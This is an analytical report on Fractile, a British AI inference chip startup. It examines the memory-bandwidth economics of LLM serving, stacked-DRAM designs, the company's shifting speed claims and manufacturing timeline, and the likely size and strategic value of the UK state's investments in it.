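Serving one user at a time leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and often occupies two bytes, so the chip does about one operation for every byte it reads. A chip capable of 2,000 trillion operations a second could do 250 in the time it takes to read one byte, so a single user would occupy 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity. Engineers call this way of comparing arithmetic with bandwidth the roofline model.

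Operators therefore group users into batches. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for every user in the batch, which makes each token much cheaper. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from batching, because different users' tokens often go to different experts.

Batching does not help with data that belongs to a single user. A model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache and rereads the whole cache for each new token. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 140 GB of weights. Patel and Singh (2026) calculated in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that this model's cache grows from 1.3 GB per user at about 4,000 tokens to 42.9 GB at about 128,000.

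The table adds a cache of 1 GB or 40 GB per user to the 100 GB example. The speeds are upper limits because they leave out the time for arithmetic and for communication between chips.

| Users in batch | Cache per user | Data read per step | Tokens a second per user, at 8 TB/s | Tokens a second in total, at 8 TB/s | Tokens a second per user, at 80 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GB | 101 GB | 79 | 79 | 792 |
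| 32 | 1 GB | 132 GB | 61 | 1,939 | 606 |
| 1 | 40 GB | 140 GB | 57 | 57 | 571 |
| 32 | 40 GB | 1,380 GB | 6 | 186 | 58 |

With short contexts, the batch of 32 produces about 25 times as many tokens as a single user would get, and each user's speed falls by only a quarter. With long contexts, it produces about three times as many, and each user's speed falls by 90%. The long-context batch also needs almost 1.4 TB of memory, far more than one GPU has, so a chip for long tasks needs memory capacity as well as bandwidth.

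An operator could use a tenfold gain in bandwidth to produce faster answers, run larger batches, or do some of both. But if the new chip cost ten times as much to buy and run, the answers would arrive sooner without becoming cheaper.

Software can also reduce the amount of data a chip has to read. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress each weight from the usual 16 bits to three or four, with little loss of accuracy. These methods also speed up GPUs, so some customers may decide they do not need a specialised chip.

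### Goodwin's figures on the memory gap

Goodwin argues that this problem has been building for decades. Stanciuc says chip performance has grown about a millionfold in 25 years while memory bandwidth has grown only about 40-fold, leaving a 25,000-fold gap.

Academic research supports the first figure but not the second. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that over 20 years the peak computing power of server hardware tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6. Over 25 years, those rates would multiply computing power by about 920,000 and bandwidth by about 356, leaving a gap of about 2,600-fold, roughly a tenth of Goodwin's.

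Goodwin's figure for bandwidth growth looks too low, at least for GPUs. Ma and Patterson report that the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs grew 17-fold between 2012 and 2022 alone, while their computing power in 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold. Goodwin may have measured bandwidth differently, for example by the speed of a single connection instead of a whole memory system. He is still right that computing power has grown faster than bandwidth, and even the smaller gap that Ma and Patterson report leaves GPUs waiting for data from memory during decode.

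### HBM, SRAM and stacked DRAM

Most AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies (separate pieces of silicon) that sit beside the processor. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares the wires that carry data between memory and processor to motorway lanes. An ordinary memory module has 64 lanes, while a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 and moves about 40 times as much data per second. The stacks have to connect along the processor's edges, so only a limited number fit.

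HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Fractile's decision to avoid HBM could therefore help with supply as well as speed.

SRAM is faster still because it sits inside the processor, but it takes up a lot of space. It costs over 100 times as much per byte as DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. An ordinary chip has room for hundreds of megabytes of SRAM at most, so a 100 GB model would need at least a hundred chips. Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, built chips around SRAM about a decade ago. Language models soon became too large for these chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM, according to Ma and Patterson.

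Fractile's current design combines DRAM and logic (the circuits that do the arithmetic) in one stack. Engineers could instead build the logic into the DRAM die, but DRAM manufacturing processes produce poor logic. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a paper proposing another stacked design, gives this as the reason chips with logic in the DRAM die have limited arithmetic power. Making the two dies separately allows manufacturers to use the process that suits each one.

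In recent research, the two dies are usually joined by hybrid bonding, which connects their copper contacts directly, without solder bumps. The connections can cover the whole surface instead of just the edge. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives a density of 110,000 connections per square millimetre when they are 3 micrometres apart, and about ten times HBM's bandwidth for the same area. *Tasa* (2025) cites one stacked DRAM with 6.2 times the bandwidth per gigabit of capacity and 4.35 times the energy efficiency of HBM3, an older generation of HBM.

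Heat is the main drawback. A stack has less surface to lose heat from than the same dies laid side by side, and hot DRAM loses its contents faster, so it has to spend more time refreshing them. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), another design study, treats temperature as a limit on a chip's speed, along with arithmetic and bandwidth. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. That would slow prefill, which needs a lot, but operators often run the two phases on different servers.

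Adding more layers of DRAM increases capacity but makes cooling harder, and eventually it stops improving speed. In simulations of an 800-square-millimetre chip, *DeepStack* (2026) found that usable bandwidth fell beyond about nine layers, mainly because the chip could not buffer enough of the data on its way from memory.

Each layer also raises the chance of a manufacturing defect. If a stack has nine dies and each has a 95% chance of being good, only 63% of stacks will work, before counting bonding faults. Manufacturers can raise that share by testing dies before bonding them and building in spare circuits.

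| Memory | Bandwidth | Capacity | Heat | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the processor | About 2 TB/s per HBM4 stack | Up to 64 GB per stack | Manageable, as the memory and processor sit side by side | Established, but expensive and scarce |
| SRAM inside the processor | Highest | Hundreds of megabytes on an ordinary chip | Low energy per read | Standard processes, but very expensive per byte |
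| DRAM stacked with logic | About ten times HBM for the same area in research designs | Much more than SRAM; depends on the number of layers | Hardest to cool | New, with added risks in bonding and testing |

The American company d-Matrix also uses this approach. Its second-generation chip, Raptor, stacks DRAM beneath the logic, according to Knight's *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (2026). d-Matrix says in *Going Vertical* that it is aiming for ten times the bandwidth and energy efficiency of HBM4. If Balderton's description of Fractile's chip is literal, Fractile puts the DRAM on top, so heat from the logic would have to pass through the memory to reach a cooler mounted above it. Ma and Patterson list the order of the dies as an open research question.

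Fractile has published few details of its own version. In its November announcement, as quoted by Evertiq, it promises "radically better bandwidth and speed than HBM" and enough capacity for the largest models at long context. The announcement does not include figures for the bandwidth, capacity or number of layers, so outsiders cannot yet check the claim.

### Did the design change?

Earlier descriptions of Fractile's chip were quite different. In July 2024, Goodwin told Kahn that Groq had moved memory closer to the processor and that Fractile was going further by combining the two in a single component. Semiconductor Digest published a launch text that also described computing in memory. In 2025, The Stack's *Pat Gelsinger backs UK AI hardware firm Fractile* contrasted this approach with keeping DRAM elsewhere in the system and with the physical bonding in high-end Nvidia hardware.

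Two accounts from 13 May 2026, the day the Series B was announced, disagree about whether the chip uses SRAM. The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) describes a chip that does its multiplication inside SRAM cells and so needs much less DRAM. But Goodwin told the Wall Street Journal that the chip used neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM, according to SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026). Goodwin's statement is better evidence because he knows the design. The Next Web probably relied on older material.

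Fractile probably changed the chip's design as well as its description. SRAM and DRAM are made differently, and a chip that computes inside SRAM cells would need major redesign to become a stack of DRAM and logic. Fractile had a good reason to switch, because models and their contexts had become too large for SRAM. Its speed claims also became more modest over the same period, which fits a move to slower but higher-capacity memory.

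However, none of these accounts mentions a redesign, and Kahn's article does not specify the type of memory. Fractile might have planned from early on to use DRAM and loosely described it as part of a single component.

If there was a switch, it happened by May 2026 and probably well before. A new chip design takes at least two years to reach full production, by Kahn's account, so a switch in early 2026 would have left very little time for a 2027 launch.

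### The speed claims

In his first public claim, in July 2024, Goodwin said Fractile could run a large language model 100 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. The evidence came entirely from computer simulations, and Semiconductor Digest called the figures "initial targets". Kahn reported that Fractile also aimed for 20 times the performance per watt of any other AI hardware.

By May 2026, investor materials claimed a chip 25 times faster than current GPU systems at a tenth of the cost, according to The Next Web, which also repeated an older claim of a 100-fold speedup. Converge Digest listed the 25-fold figure as a target. By then, Fractile had disclosed results from simulations and from what The Next Web called "small-silicon" tests, but no full-scale comparison with GPUs.

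| Date | Claimed speed | Baseline | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100 times faster | Nvidia's GPUs | Simulations only |
| May 2026 | 25 times faster | Current GPU systems | Simulations and small test silicon |
| May 2026 | About 1,200 tokens a second, or 30 times faster | Typical industry speed | A target that an investor described |
| November 2026 | Up to 10 times faster | Not specified in Stanciuc's article | Prototypes, but no production chip |

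The claims are not strictly comparable, because GPUs have improved since 2024. By Ma and Patterson's figures, Nvidia's Rubin GPU, introduced in 2026, has about four times the memory bandwidth of the H100, from 2022. If speed depended only on memory bandwidth, a chip 100 times as fast as an H100 would be about 25 times as fast as a Rubin. Better GPUs could explain the drop from 100 to 25, but a further drop to 10 suggests that Fractile also lowered its expectations or started using a stricter comparison.

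The target of 1,200 tokens a second comes from Felicis, which says the industry is at about a thirtieth of that, or 40. The difference would matter most for long tasks, some of which already require tens of millions of tokens, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI chip startup Fractile raises $220M* (2026). Writing 10 million tokens one after another takes a model almost three days at 40 tokens a second and about two hours and twenty minutes at 1,200.

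Published figures for stacked DRAM give some idea of whether this is feasible. The memory that *Tasa* cites can deliver 34 GB a second for each gigabit of capacity, so a chip could read all of it about 272 times a second. If a model filled that memory and used every weight for every token, it could generate at most about 272 tokens a second for each user.

Fractile could reach 1,200 with better memory, or by spreading the model over more than four times as many chips as are needed to hold it. A mixture-of-experts model that reads less than a quarter of its weights per token, as many large ones do, would also help. The target is therefore plausible for small batches, but harder to reach while serving many users cheaply.

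The latest claim, up to 10 times faster, is more in line with other work on stacked DRAM. But if a GPU system spends 90% of its time reading memory and 10% on other work, such as communication between chips, ten times the bandwidth makes the whole system only about 5.3 times faster. To make the system 10 times faster, Fractile would have to speed up the other work too.

A convincing test would run the same model on Fractile's system and a current GPU system, with the same numerical precision, context length and number of users, and report the cost and power use of each. Otherwise, "faster" could mean either quicker answers for one user or more total output, and the table of batch sizes above shows how different those are.

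The existing test results may be a poor guide to the product's performance. If Fractile changed its design, some of the small test chips may have used the old one. Stanciuc mentions prototypes but gives no measurements from them. In its press release, the Cabinet Office promises faster, cheaper and more efficient hardware but gives no speed figure, so the state's decision to invest does not provide public evidence of the chip's speed either.

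### The reported Anthropic order

Fractile's first customer is likely to be Anthropic, but neither company has confirmed an order. In early May, several outlets reported early discussions, according to The Next Web. In August, Bloomberg reported an initial agreement worth roughly $250 million. Its unnamed sources said Fractile intended to expand the contract, Dina wrote, though the companies had not settled how large it could grow.

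The Financial Times used weaker wording in November. According to Stanciuc's summary, Anthropic "has expressed interest" in becoming an early customer, which suggests that it had not placed a firm order.

The two reports could both be right if the agreement was a letter of intent or depended on the chip passing tests. Anthropic might also have become less committed after August, or the newspapers' sources might have described the same talks differently. The safest reading is that Anthropic plans to make a first purchase of about $250 million if the chips work, so the sum is not secure revenue.

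A company selling shares to the public has to disclose contracts that are important to its business, so its prospectus can be firmer evidence than anonymous sources. Anthropic's prospectus could settle the matter if it named Fractile. An omission would prove little, since a $250 million commitment might be too small for a company of Anthropic's size to list separately.

Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it could try an unproven supplier like Fractile without depending on it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was exploring chips of its own, which could eventually make it a competitor to Fractile.

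A customer like Anthropic would also make Fractile's software problem easier. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming system for its GPUs, has a large community of developers, and several earlier chip startups failed to attract enough of them. Fractile is writing its own software, which Goodwin told Kahn could be simpler than CUDA because the chip doesn't have to do everything a GPU does. With one large customer, Fractile could first focus on running a few models well, then try to support other customers' models later.

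### What has to happen before chips ship in 2027

The next milestone in May was tape-out, when a company sends its finished design to the factory. After that, Fractile has several steps to complete:

1. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) has to produce the logic dies, and a memory manufacturer the custom DRAM.
2. One of them, or a packaging company, has to bond the dies together.
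3. Fractile has to test the first samples and correct any faults. A serious fault means changing the design and waiting months for new chips.
4. Fractile has to build the chips into servers and get customers' models running on them.
5. The manufacturers have to increase production while keeping the share of faulty chips low enough for Fractile to make money.

The first samples of an advanced chip might come back roughly six months after tape-out. If Fractile needs one corrected version, it could take a year from tape-out to have chips to sell, so it would have to tape out around the end of 2026 to deliver by the end of 2027. A second correction would probably push the launch into 2028.

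Fractile did not name the foundry, the DRAM supplier or the company that will do the bonding in its November announcement. Its plan to expand in Taiwan suggests a Taiwanese manufacturer, possibly TSMC, the largest foundry, which offers both advanced logic and hybrid bonding, but this is a guess. Fractile has almost certainly chosen a foundry already, because engineers have to design a chip for a particular factory's process and would need to redo much of the work if they switched late in the project.

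Fractile may depend on its manufacturers more than most chip designers do. Both Felicis and Tech.eu list "foundry process innovation" as part of the company's work, which suggests that it wants changes to the manufacturing process. Such changes could give it an advantage that competitors would struggle to copy, but would also leave it with fewer alternatives if a supplier ran into trouble.

The bonding may be less dense in practice than in research papers, because the first companies to use a new process often choose an easier version of it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap* puts TSMC's connections at 6 micrometres apart today, with 4.5 planned for 2029. Fujitsu's Monaka, a processor due for volume production in 2027, uses a spacing of 9 micrometres. That allows about 12,000 connections per square millimetre, a ninth of the 110,000 possible at 3 micrometres. Other bonding methods,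 especially those that join whole wafers, can achieve finer spacing, so Fractile's connections could be denser than these.

The hardest part of manufacturing would come after a successful tape-out. SemiWiki makes this point about Socionext, a chip designer that completed two tape-outs of multi-die chips in seven months but still faced hurdles with yield (the share of chips that work), testing, and the supply of advanced packaging.

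Custom DRAM could be another bottleneck. Downing (2026), in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*, describes a Taiwanese memory designer that is also working on DRAM bonded directly to processors. The company earns its money from design fees for now and expects to ship the stacked memory in 2027, the same year as Fractile's launch. Fractile avoids HBM but is still exposed to the wider memory market. Ma and Patterson note that prices of all kinds of memory surged in 2026.

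A delay would also reduce the chip's advantage over GPUs. The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, or about 24% a year. If that rate continued, a one-year delay would cut a tenfold bandwidth advantage over HBM to about eightfold.

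## How large the state's stakes are

The government did not disclose how much the Sovereign AI Fund or the British Business Bank paid for their Fractile shares. The Sovereign AI Fund probably paid around £10 million for about 0.2% of Fractile, since that is the most it says it invests in one company. The Telegraph's report that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds" is very likely wrong. The bank's contribution is harder to estimate.

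On 7 December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) again mentioned both bodies' investments in Fractile, without giving the amounts.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

The UK government launched the £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 to support British AI startups. Some of that money may pay for things other than shares. The fund also offers startups up to 1 million hours of computing time on public supercomputers, fast-tracked visas for their recruits, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million.

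The government owns the fund, but ministers are not supposed to choose its investments. According to *Sovereign AI Fund*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an investment committee makes the decisions without political interference. In April, questions in Parliament about the fund went to the science and technology department. The Cabinet Office has published the fund's recent investment news, so responsibility for the fund has probably moved there.

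EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* names James Wise, a partner at Balderton, as the fund's chair. Balderton also invested in the Fractile round. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because public funds often recruit experienced investors and Britain's venture market is small. The usual safeguard is to declare the interest and stay out of the decision. It is not publicly known whether Wise did so.

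The fund's strategy is to invest up to £10 million at a time, usually in early-stage companies, on market terms and alongside private investors, according to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). It has "delegated authority", which normally means that it can approve deals up to some limit without asking ministers or the Treasury. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament that the fund operates on a commercial basis and that companies undergo due diligence before they receive money, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

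If the fund kept to market terms, it probably bought the same kind of shares as the private investors, at the price the four leads had negotiated. It may also have asked Fractile for additional commitments. Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*, written around the time of the launch, noted that other national funds often want companies to keep their research in the country, and that it was not yet clear what Sovereign AI would seek.

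### What the Budget changed

The October Budget gave the fund more money, but official accounts differ on how much. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £60 million for direct investment in British AI companies. On Budget day, Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported that the Budget had confirmed this sum. But on 23 November the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the increase at £140 million.

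The £140 million figure fits better with the fund's website, which by early December described a fund of "£600M+". Adding £140 million to the original £500 million gives £640 million, while adding £60 million gives only £560 million. Both figures could be right if £60 million was for buying shares and the other £80 million was for something else, such as computing time or grants.

The new money in the Budget probably did not pay for the Fractile shares, though the government's press release could give that impression because it ends with a reference to the Budget. Fractile reportedly issued the shares by 23 October, the day before the Treasury announced the increase and five days before the Budget.

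The Budget did not change the fund's advertised investment size either. Its website gave a range of £1 million to £10 million in both October and early December. The only sign of a higher limit is the site's description in search engine results, which in October said up to £20 million. That could be an old or planned limit, or the sum of two separate offers of up to £10 million each, one in equity and the other in awards and contracts.

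### The British Business Bank

The British Business Bank is older and much larger. The business secretary oversees it, while its managers and board decide on individual investments. The 2025 Spending Review raised its total financial capacity to £25.6 billion. That figure covers loans, guarantees and investments built up over many years, so only a small part is available for buying shares in technology companies in any one year.

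The bank usually puts its venture money into private funds, which choose the companies, according to Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*. The Sovereign AI Fund picks companies itself, which the law firm describes as a different kind of risk. The bank invested in Fractile directly, as the fund does.

The two bodies had already invested together at least once. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists the bank as a co-investor in Ineffable Intelligence, which develops new learning algorithms and was among the Sovereign AI Fund's first investments.

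The bank's investment in Fractile was probably well below £150 million, its largest commitment to a private fund. In June 2026 it agreed to put up to that amount into a new British hardware fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. A fund spreads its money over many companies and several years, and the bank would be unlikely to risk nearly as much on one company with no product on sale. Investments of £5 million and £50 million are both plausible.

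### What different sums would buy

The table shows the stake a public investor would have received for various sums, if the round raised £539 million and left Fractile worth £5.24 billion ($7 billion).

| Sum invested | Stake in Fractile | Share of the round | Share of the original £500 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| £10 million | 0.19% | 1.9% | 2% |
| £20 million | 0.38% | 3.7% | 4% |
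| £50 million | 0.95% | 9.3% | 10% |
| £200 million | 3.8% | 37% | 40% |

The last column applies only to the Sovereign AI Fund. A public investor that bought at the lower valuation would own more for the same money. At half the price, for instance, £10 million would have bought almost 0.4%.

All the new investors together bought about 10% of the company. At least 20 investors took part besides the two public bodies, so the two must have bought much less than 10% in this round. A combined 1% stake would have cost them about £52 million. If the Sovereign AI Fund paid £10 million, the bank would have had to supply the other £42 million. A combined stake of under 1% therefore seems more likely than not, but the uncertainty about the bank makes this a weak conclusion.

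Even a small stake could make a good return. If Fractile's share price rose tenfold, £10 million of shares would be worth £100 million, a fifth of the fund's original budget. The fund could lose the whole £10 million without much damage to the rest of its portfolio, but a £200 million loss would be far more serious.

### The Telegraph's figure

The Telegraph's claim is available through a short summary by Telecompaper, so the wording may not be the newspaper's own. Telecompaper attributes the "hundreds of millions of pounds" to the Sovereign AI Fund alone. Taken literally, that means at least £200 million, or 20 times the fund's advertised maximum.

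There are some reasons to take the claim seriously. The Telegraph knew about the state's involvement before the official announcement, so it had a source close to the deal, and its estimate of the round, around $700 million, was nearly right. The fund's published range describes its normal practice and may not be a legal limit. Fractile was already an unusual choice for a fund that mostly backs early-stage companies, since it was raising a Series C at a valuation of billions of pounds. Sovereign AI now describes its range as "Pre-Seed to Growth", which could include older companies, but it has kept the £10 million maximum.

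The evidence against the claim is stronger. A £200 million investment would have used 40% of a six-month-old fund meant to back British AI companies in several fields. By August the fund had bought shares in only five companies, the fifth being the chip designer Olix, according to Telecompaper's *AI chip start-up Olix wins equity investment from Sovereign AI fund*. A fund can put this much of its money into one company, but doing so would have been a drastic change from investing up to £10 million at a time.

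A £200 million payment by the fund would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of the round, because all the other investors, including the four leads, would then have supplied only £339 million. Even if the leads had provided three quarters of that, they would have averaged about £64 million each, less than a third of the state's contribution. The state would almost certainly have been the largest investor, yet neither the company nor the government described it as a lead.

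The round's growth since August is weak evidence for the same conclusion. If the public bodies joined late and supplied the whole $120 million increase (about £90 million), they would have paid less than half of £200 million between them. But they may already have been part of the August total.

The government's silence about the amount is only weak evidence that it is small, because withholding such figures may be routine. Ministers do like to publicise large investments, and the government advertised the bank's £150 million commitment to Playground's fund as its largest ever. But the Cabinet Office also left out the fund's contribution when it announced an investment in Agon, a defence AI company that raised $70 million in November.

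The Telegraph's figure would be too high even if it included other public support, such as the government's plan to buy Fractile's chips. The purchase contracts announced in December are worth £146.8 million in total, and Fractile shares them with two other companies. If Fractile received all of that money and £10 million of investment, it would get about £157 million.

Even with the British Business Bank's investment, the public total probably did not reach £200 million. If the Sovereign AI Fund paid £10 million, the bank would have had to pay £190 million, which is more than its largest commitment to any private fund.

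The most likely explanation is that someone confused the state's contribution with the whole round. A round of about $700 million is worth hundreds of millions of pounds, and a journalist could easily have changed the meaning of a sentence about the fund joining such a round by shortening it. Telecompaper's summary describes the fund as one of several new investors taking a stake, which fits a modest contribution better than a dominant one.

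The Sovereign AI Fund probably contributed up to £20 million, with £10 million the best single guess. It may have made an exception and paid several tens of millions. A payment of £200 million or more cannot be ruled out until the shareholder records are public, but the fund would have had to abandon its stated limits for one company without telling anyone.

### Indirect public holdings

The British state also has an interest in Fractile through other investors it helps finance. These holdings do not appear under the government's name, and the fund managers decide how to vote the shares and when to sell them.

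**The NATO Innovation Fund** jointly led Fractile's seed round in 2024. Britain is one of 24 countries that finance the fund, so British taxpayers own part of whatever shares it still holds. The size of its holding is not public. If, hypothetically, it owned 2% of Fractile and Britain had supplied a tenth of the fund's money, the British share would be 0.2%, worth about £10.5 million at the Series C price. That is slightly more than the Sovereign AI Fund's likely investment, but taxpayers would have paid far less for it because the NATO fund bought so early.

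The British Business Bank owns part of Oxford Science Enterprises, which also jointly led the seed round. Business Quarter reported in November 2026 that the bank's holding was worth £43 million. That figure covers the bank's interest in all the companies Oxford Science Enterprises has backed, so the part that comes from Fractile must be smaller.

If the bank owned 5% of Oxford Science Enterprises, and Oxford Science Enterprises owned 3% of Fractile, the bank's indirect stake would be 0.15%, worth about £7.9 million. The £43 million valuation may also predate the Series C and so exclude the latest rise in Fractile's share price.

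**Private funds that the bank backs.** The bank has money in many venture funds, and any of them might own Fractile shares. It recently backed a $525 million AI fund run by Intrepid Growth Partners. The fund's other backers include Temasek, Singapore's state investor, and two Canadian state corporations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*). Intrepid is not among Fractile's named investors. If a fund like this bought 1% of Fractile and the bank had supplied a tenth of the fund's money, the bank would indirectly own 0.1% of Fractile.

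The London venture firms among Fractile's backers (Balderton, 20VC and Kindred Capital) are the most obvious places to look for such links. A venture firm usually runs several separate funds, so a link exists only if the bank put money into the fund that bought the Fractile shares.

Playground's new fund could become another route. It will invest in British hardware companies, and Fractile's adviser Pat Gelsinger joined Playground as a partner in 2025. There is no sign so far that the fund has bought Fractile shares.

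Together, these holdings could equal or exceed the Sovereign AI Fund's direct stake, because the earliest investors paid so little for their shares. But nobody outside the funds can add them up yet, and an estimate based on the examples above would be little more than a guess.

### Public money that does not buy shares

Fractile has also received or been promised public money in forms that do not normally make the state a shareholder. One example is ARIA's £5 million research award of 2024. At the Series C price, £5 million would buy about 0.1% of Fractile.

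The December purchase contracts are a different kind of support. Under what it calls an Advanced Market Commitment, the government has agreed to buy AI hardware early from Fractile, Olix and Lumai, a British company. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade gives the total as £146.8 million. An equal split would give Fractile about £49 million, but the actual shares may be quite different. The chips are meant for the AI Research Resource, a set of public computers for researchers.

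A state contract to buy Fractile's hardware could easily be worth more to the company than the Sovereign AI Fund's investment. A sale brings in revenue without diluting shareholders, and it gives Fractile another early customer besides Anthropic. But Fractile has to spend much of that revenue on making the hardware, whereas it can spend money from new shares on anything it needs. Adding the contracts to the equity investments would therefore give a misleading total for the state's stake.

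### Documents that would settle the sums

Fractile's shareholder records are the best place to find the size of the state's stakes. For example, if the company's returns show that Series C shares cost £50 each, and its next shareholder list shows that the Sovereign AI Fund owns 200,000 of them, the fund paid £10 million.

| Document | What it should show | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fractile's returns of newly issued shares | Number of shares and price paid | Need not name the buyers |
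| Fractile's next yearly update on its shareholders | Number of shares each registered owner holds | A subsidiary or another company may hold the shares for a public body |
| Cabinet Office annual accounts | Value of the Sovereign AI Fund's investments | May combine several companies into one figure |
| British Business Bank annual report, and its subsidiaries' accounts | Direct investments and the private funds the bank backs | May give totals for each programme instead of each company |
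| Reports from Oxford Science Enterprises and the NATO Innovation Fund | Their holdings in Fractile | May not give the size of each stake |

The shareholder update is likely to be the most useful, because it should cover both public bodies and several of the indirect investors. The government's accounts will take longer. The first to include the Fractile investment will cover the financial year to March 2027 and will probably appear some months later.

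A member of Parliament could get an answer sooner by asking a minister for the two amounts, and anyone can make a freedom of information request. Ministers may refuse, arguing that disclosure would harm commercial interests, but that argument will weaken once the shareholder list is public.

The government's public database of subsidies is less likely to help. Public bodies have to record most subsidies above £100,000 there, but an investment made on the same terms as private investors does not normally count as a subsidy. If Fractile has no entry, that would be consistent with the government's claim that it invested on market terms, but it would not show how much the government paid.

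## Whether public investment gives Britain control of the technology

The British state's small stake in Fractile gives it almost no control over the company's technology. Laws on takeovers and exports give it more control, and its purchases of Fractile's chips may too. It could use all of these without owning shares. The investment may still make money for taxpayers or encourage Fractile to grow in Britain, though there is little public evidence so far that it changed the company's plans.

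### The government's case

Ministers argue that Britain loses the gains from its own inventions, that designing chips at home would make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, and that public investment can keep companies, jobs and profits in Britain. They present Fractile as a good company to back for these reasons.

**Lost gains.** The Cabinet Office says that the rewards of British breakthroughs have too often gone elsewhere. But a company that relies on foreign investors still pays wages and taxes in Britain, and if it is sold abroad, its founders and early backers can put the proceeds into new companies. Foreign investors also pay for growth that might not happen otherwise, as the American firms that led Fractile's last two rounds did. Ministers could reply that foreign owners collect the later profits and choose where to expand, and that these can be worth far more than the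 sale price. That is true of companies that succeed, but many would have failed without a foreign buyer.

The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, about the chip designer Olix, estimates that 5% of the global AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, assuming the market reaches $1 trillion in the early 2030s. The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) gives about the same market size for the whole semiconductor industry in 2030, so the estimate looks optimistic. Much of the revenue would also leave Britain, because British chip designers pay foreign factories and memory makers and often have foreign shareholders.

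The head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, warned in October that the country should not rely on foreign AI that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). A British chip would only partly solve that problem, since Britain would also need models to run on it and data centres to house it.

Fractile would protect Britain against some supply disruptions but not others. If Nvidia ran short of GPUs or served American customers first, Britain would have another supplier. But if Fractile's chips were made in Taiwan, a blockade that stopped exports from the island would cut off both companies' supply. The United States could also restrict Fractile's chips, because it claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, and chip designers everywhere rely on American design software. In all these cases, chips already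 installed in Britain would keep working, whether they were Fractile's or Nvidia's.

The government replies that it isn't trying to make Britain self-sufficient. Sovereign AI describes its aim as a "sovereign edge" in areas where Britain is already strong, rather than walling off the whole industry. A minister said in a Lords debate on 1 June that the fund should reduce strategic dependence and give Britain a stake in the AI economy. On this view, Britain gains bargaining power if other countries need its chips. That is reasonable in principle, but foreign customers would have to find Fractile hard to replace, and Fractile has not yet sold them anything.

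The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March that the fund would keep strategically important companies in Britain, according to Parallel Parliament. But the fund does not require companies to stay, as Travers Smith pointed out. It relies on incentives, such as free computing time for startups that do substantial AI research in Britain. It also pays the legal fees of startups that want to restructure as British companies, according to Mishcon de Reya.

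In the Lords debate, a peer asked how the government would keep growing companies headquartered in Britain. The minister pointed to public computing power, state purchasing and AI growth zones (areas set aside for data centres), but mentioned no power to stop a company leaving. These incentives let the company make the final decision, but they may be the better policy, because founders might refuse money that restricted a future sale.

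Fractile is based in Britain and fits Sovereign AI's interest in efficient computing. Joséphine Kant, an investment partner at the fund, said in the Cabinet Office's press release that Fractile could compete with the best in the world. But Sovereign AI says its backing makes the most difference to young companies, and Fractile was well past that stage.

A better argument for choosing Fractile is that British companies tend to turn to foreign investors at this later stage. Travers Smith identifies growth funding, rather than seed funding, as the country's main weakness. However, a fund that normally invests up to £10 million can do little about a shortage of money in rounds of more than £500 million.

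### Control over design, manufacture, ownership, customers and work

"Sovereign capability" can refer to several kinds of control, and a country can have some without the others. The table compares Fractile with two older British chip designers, Graphcore and Arm.

| Kind of control | Fractile | Graphcore | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | British company with its own chip design | British company with its own chip designs | British company that licenses its designs worldwide |
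| Manufacture | Suppliers undisclosed, probably abroad | Taiwan | Mostly in Asia |
| Ownership | Founder, staff and investors, many of them American | SoftBank, a Japanese technology group | Mostly SoftBank, with shares listed in New York |
| Customers | Probably Anthropic first, plus the British state | Struggled to win enough of them | Chip and device companies worldwide |
| Place of work | Mainly London and Bristol | Headquarters in Bristol, with teams abroad | Headquarters in Cambridge, with large teams abroad |

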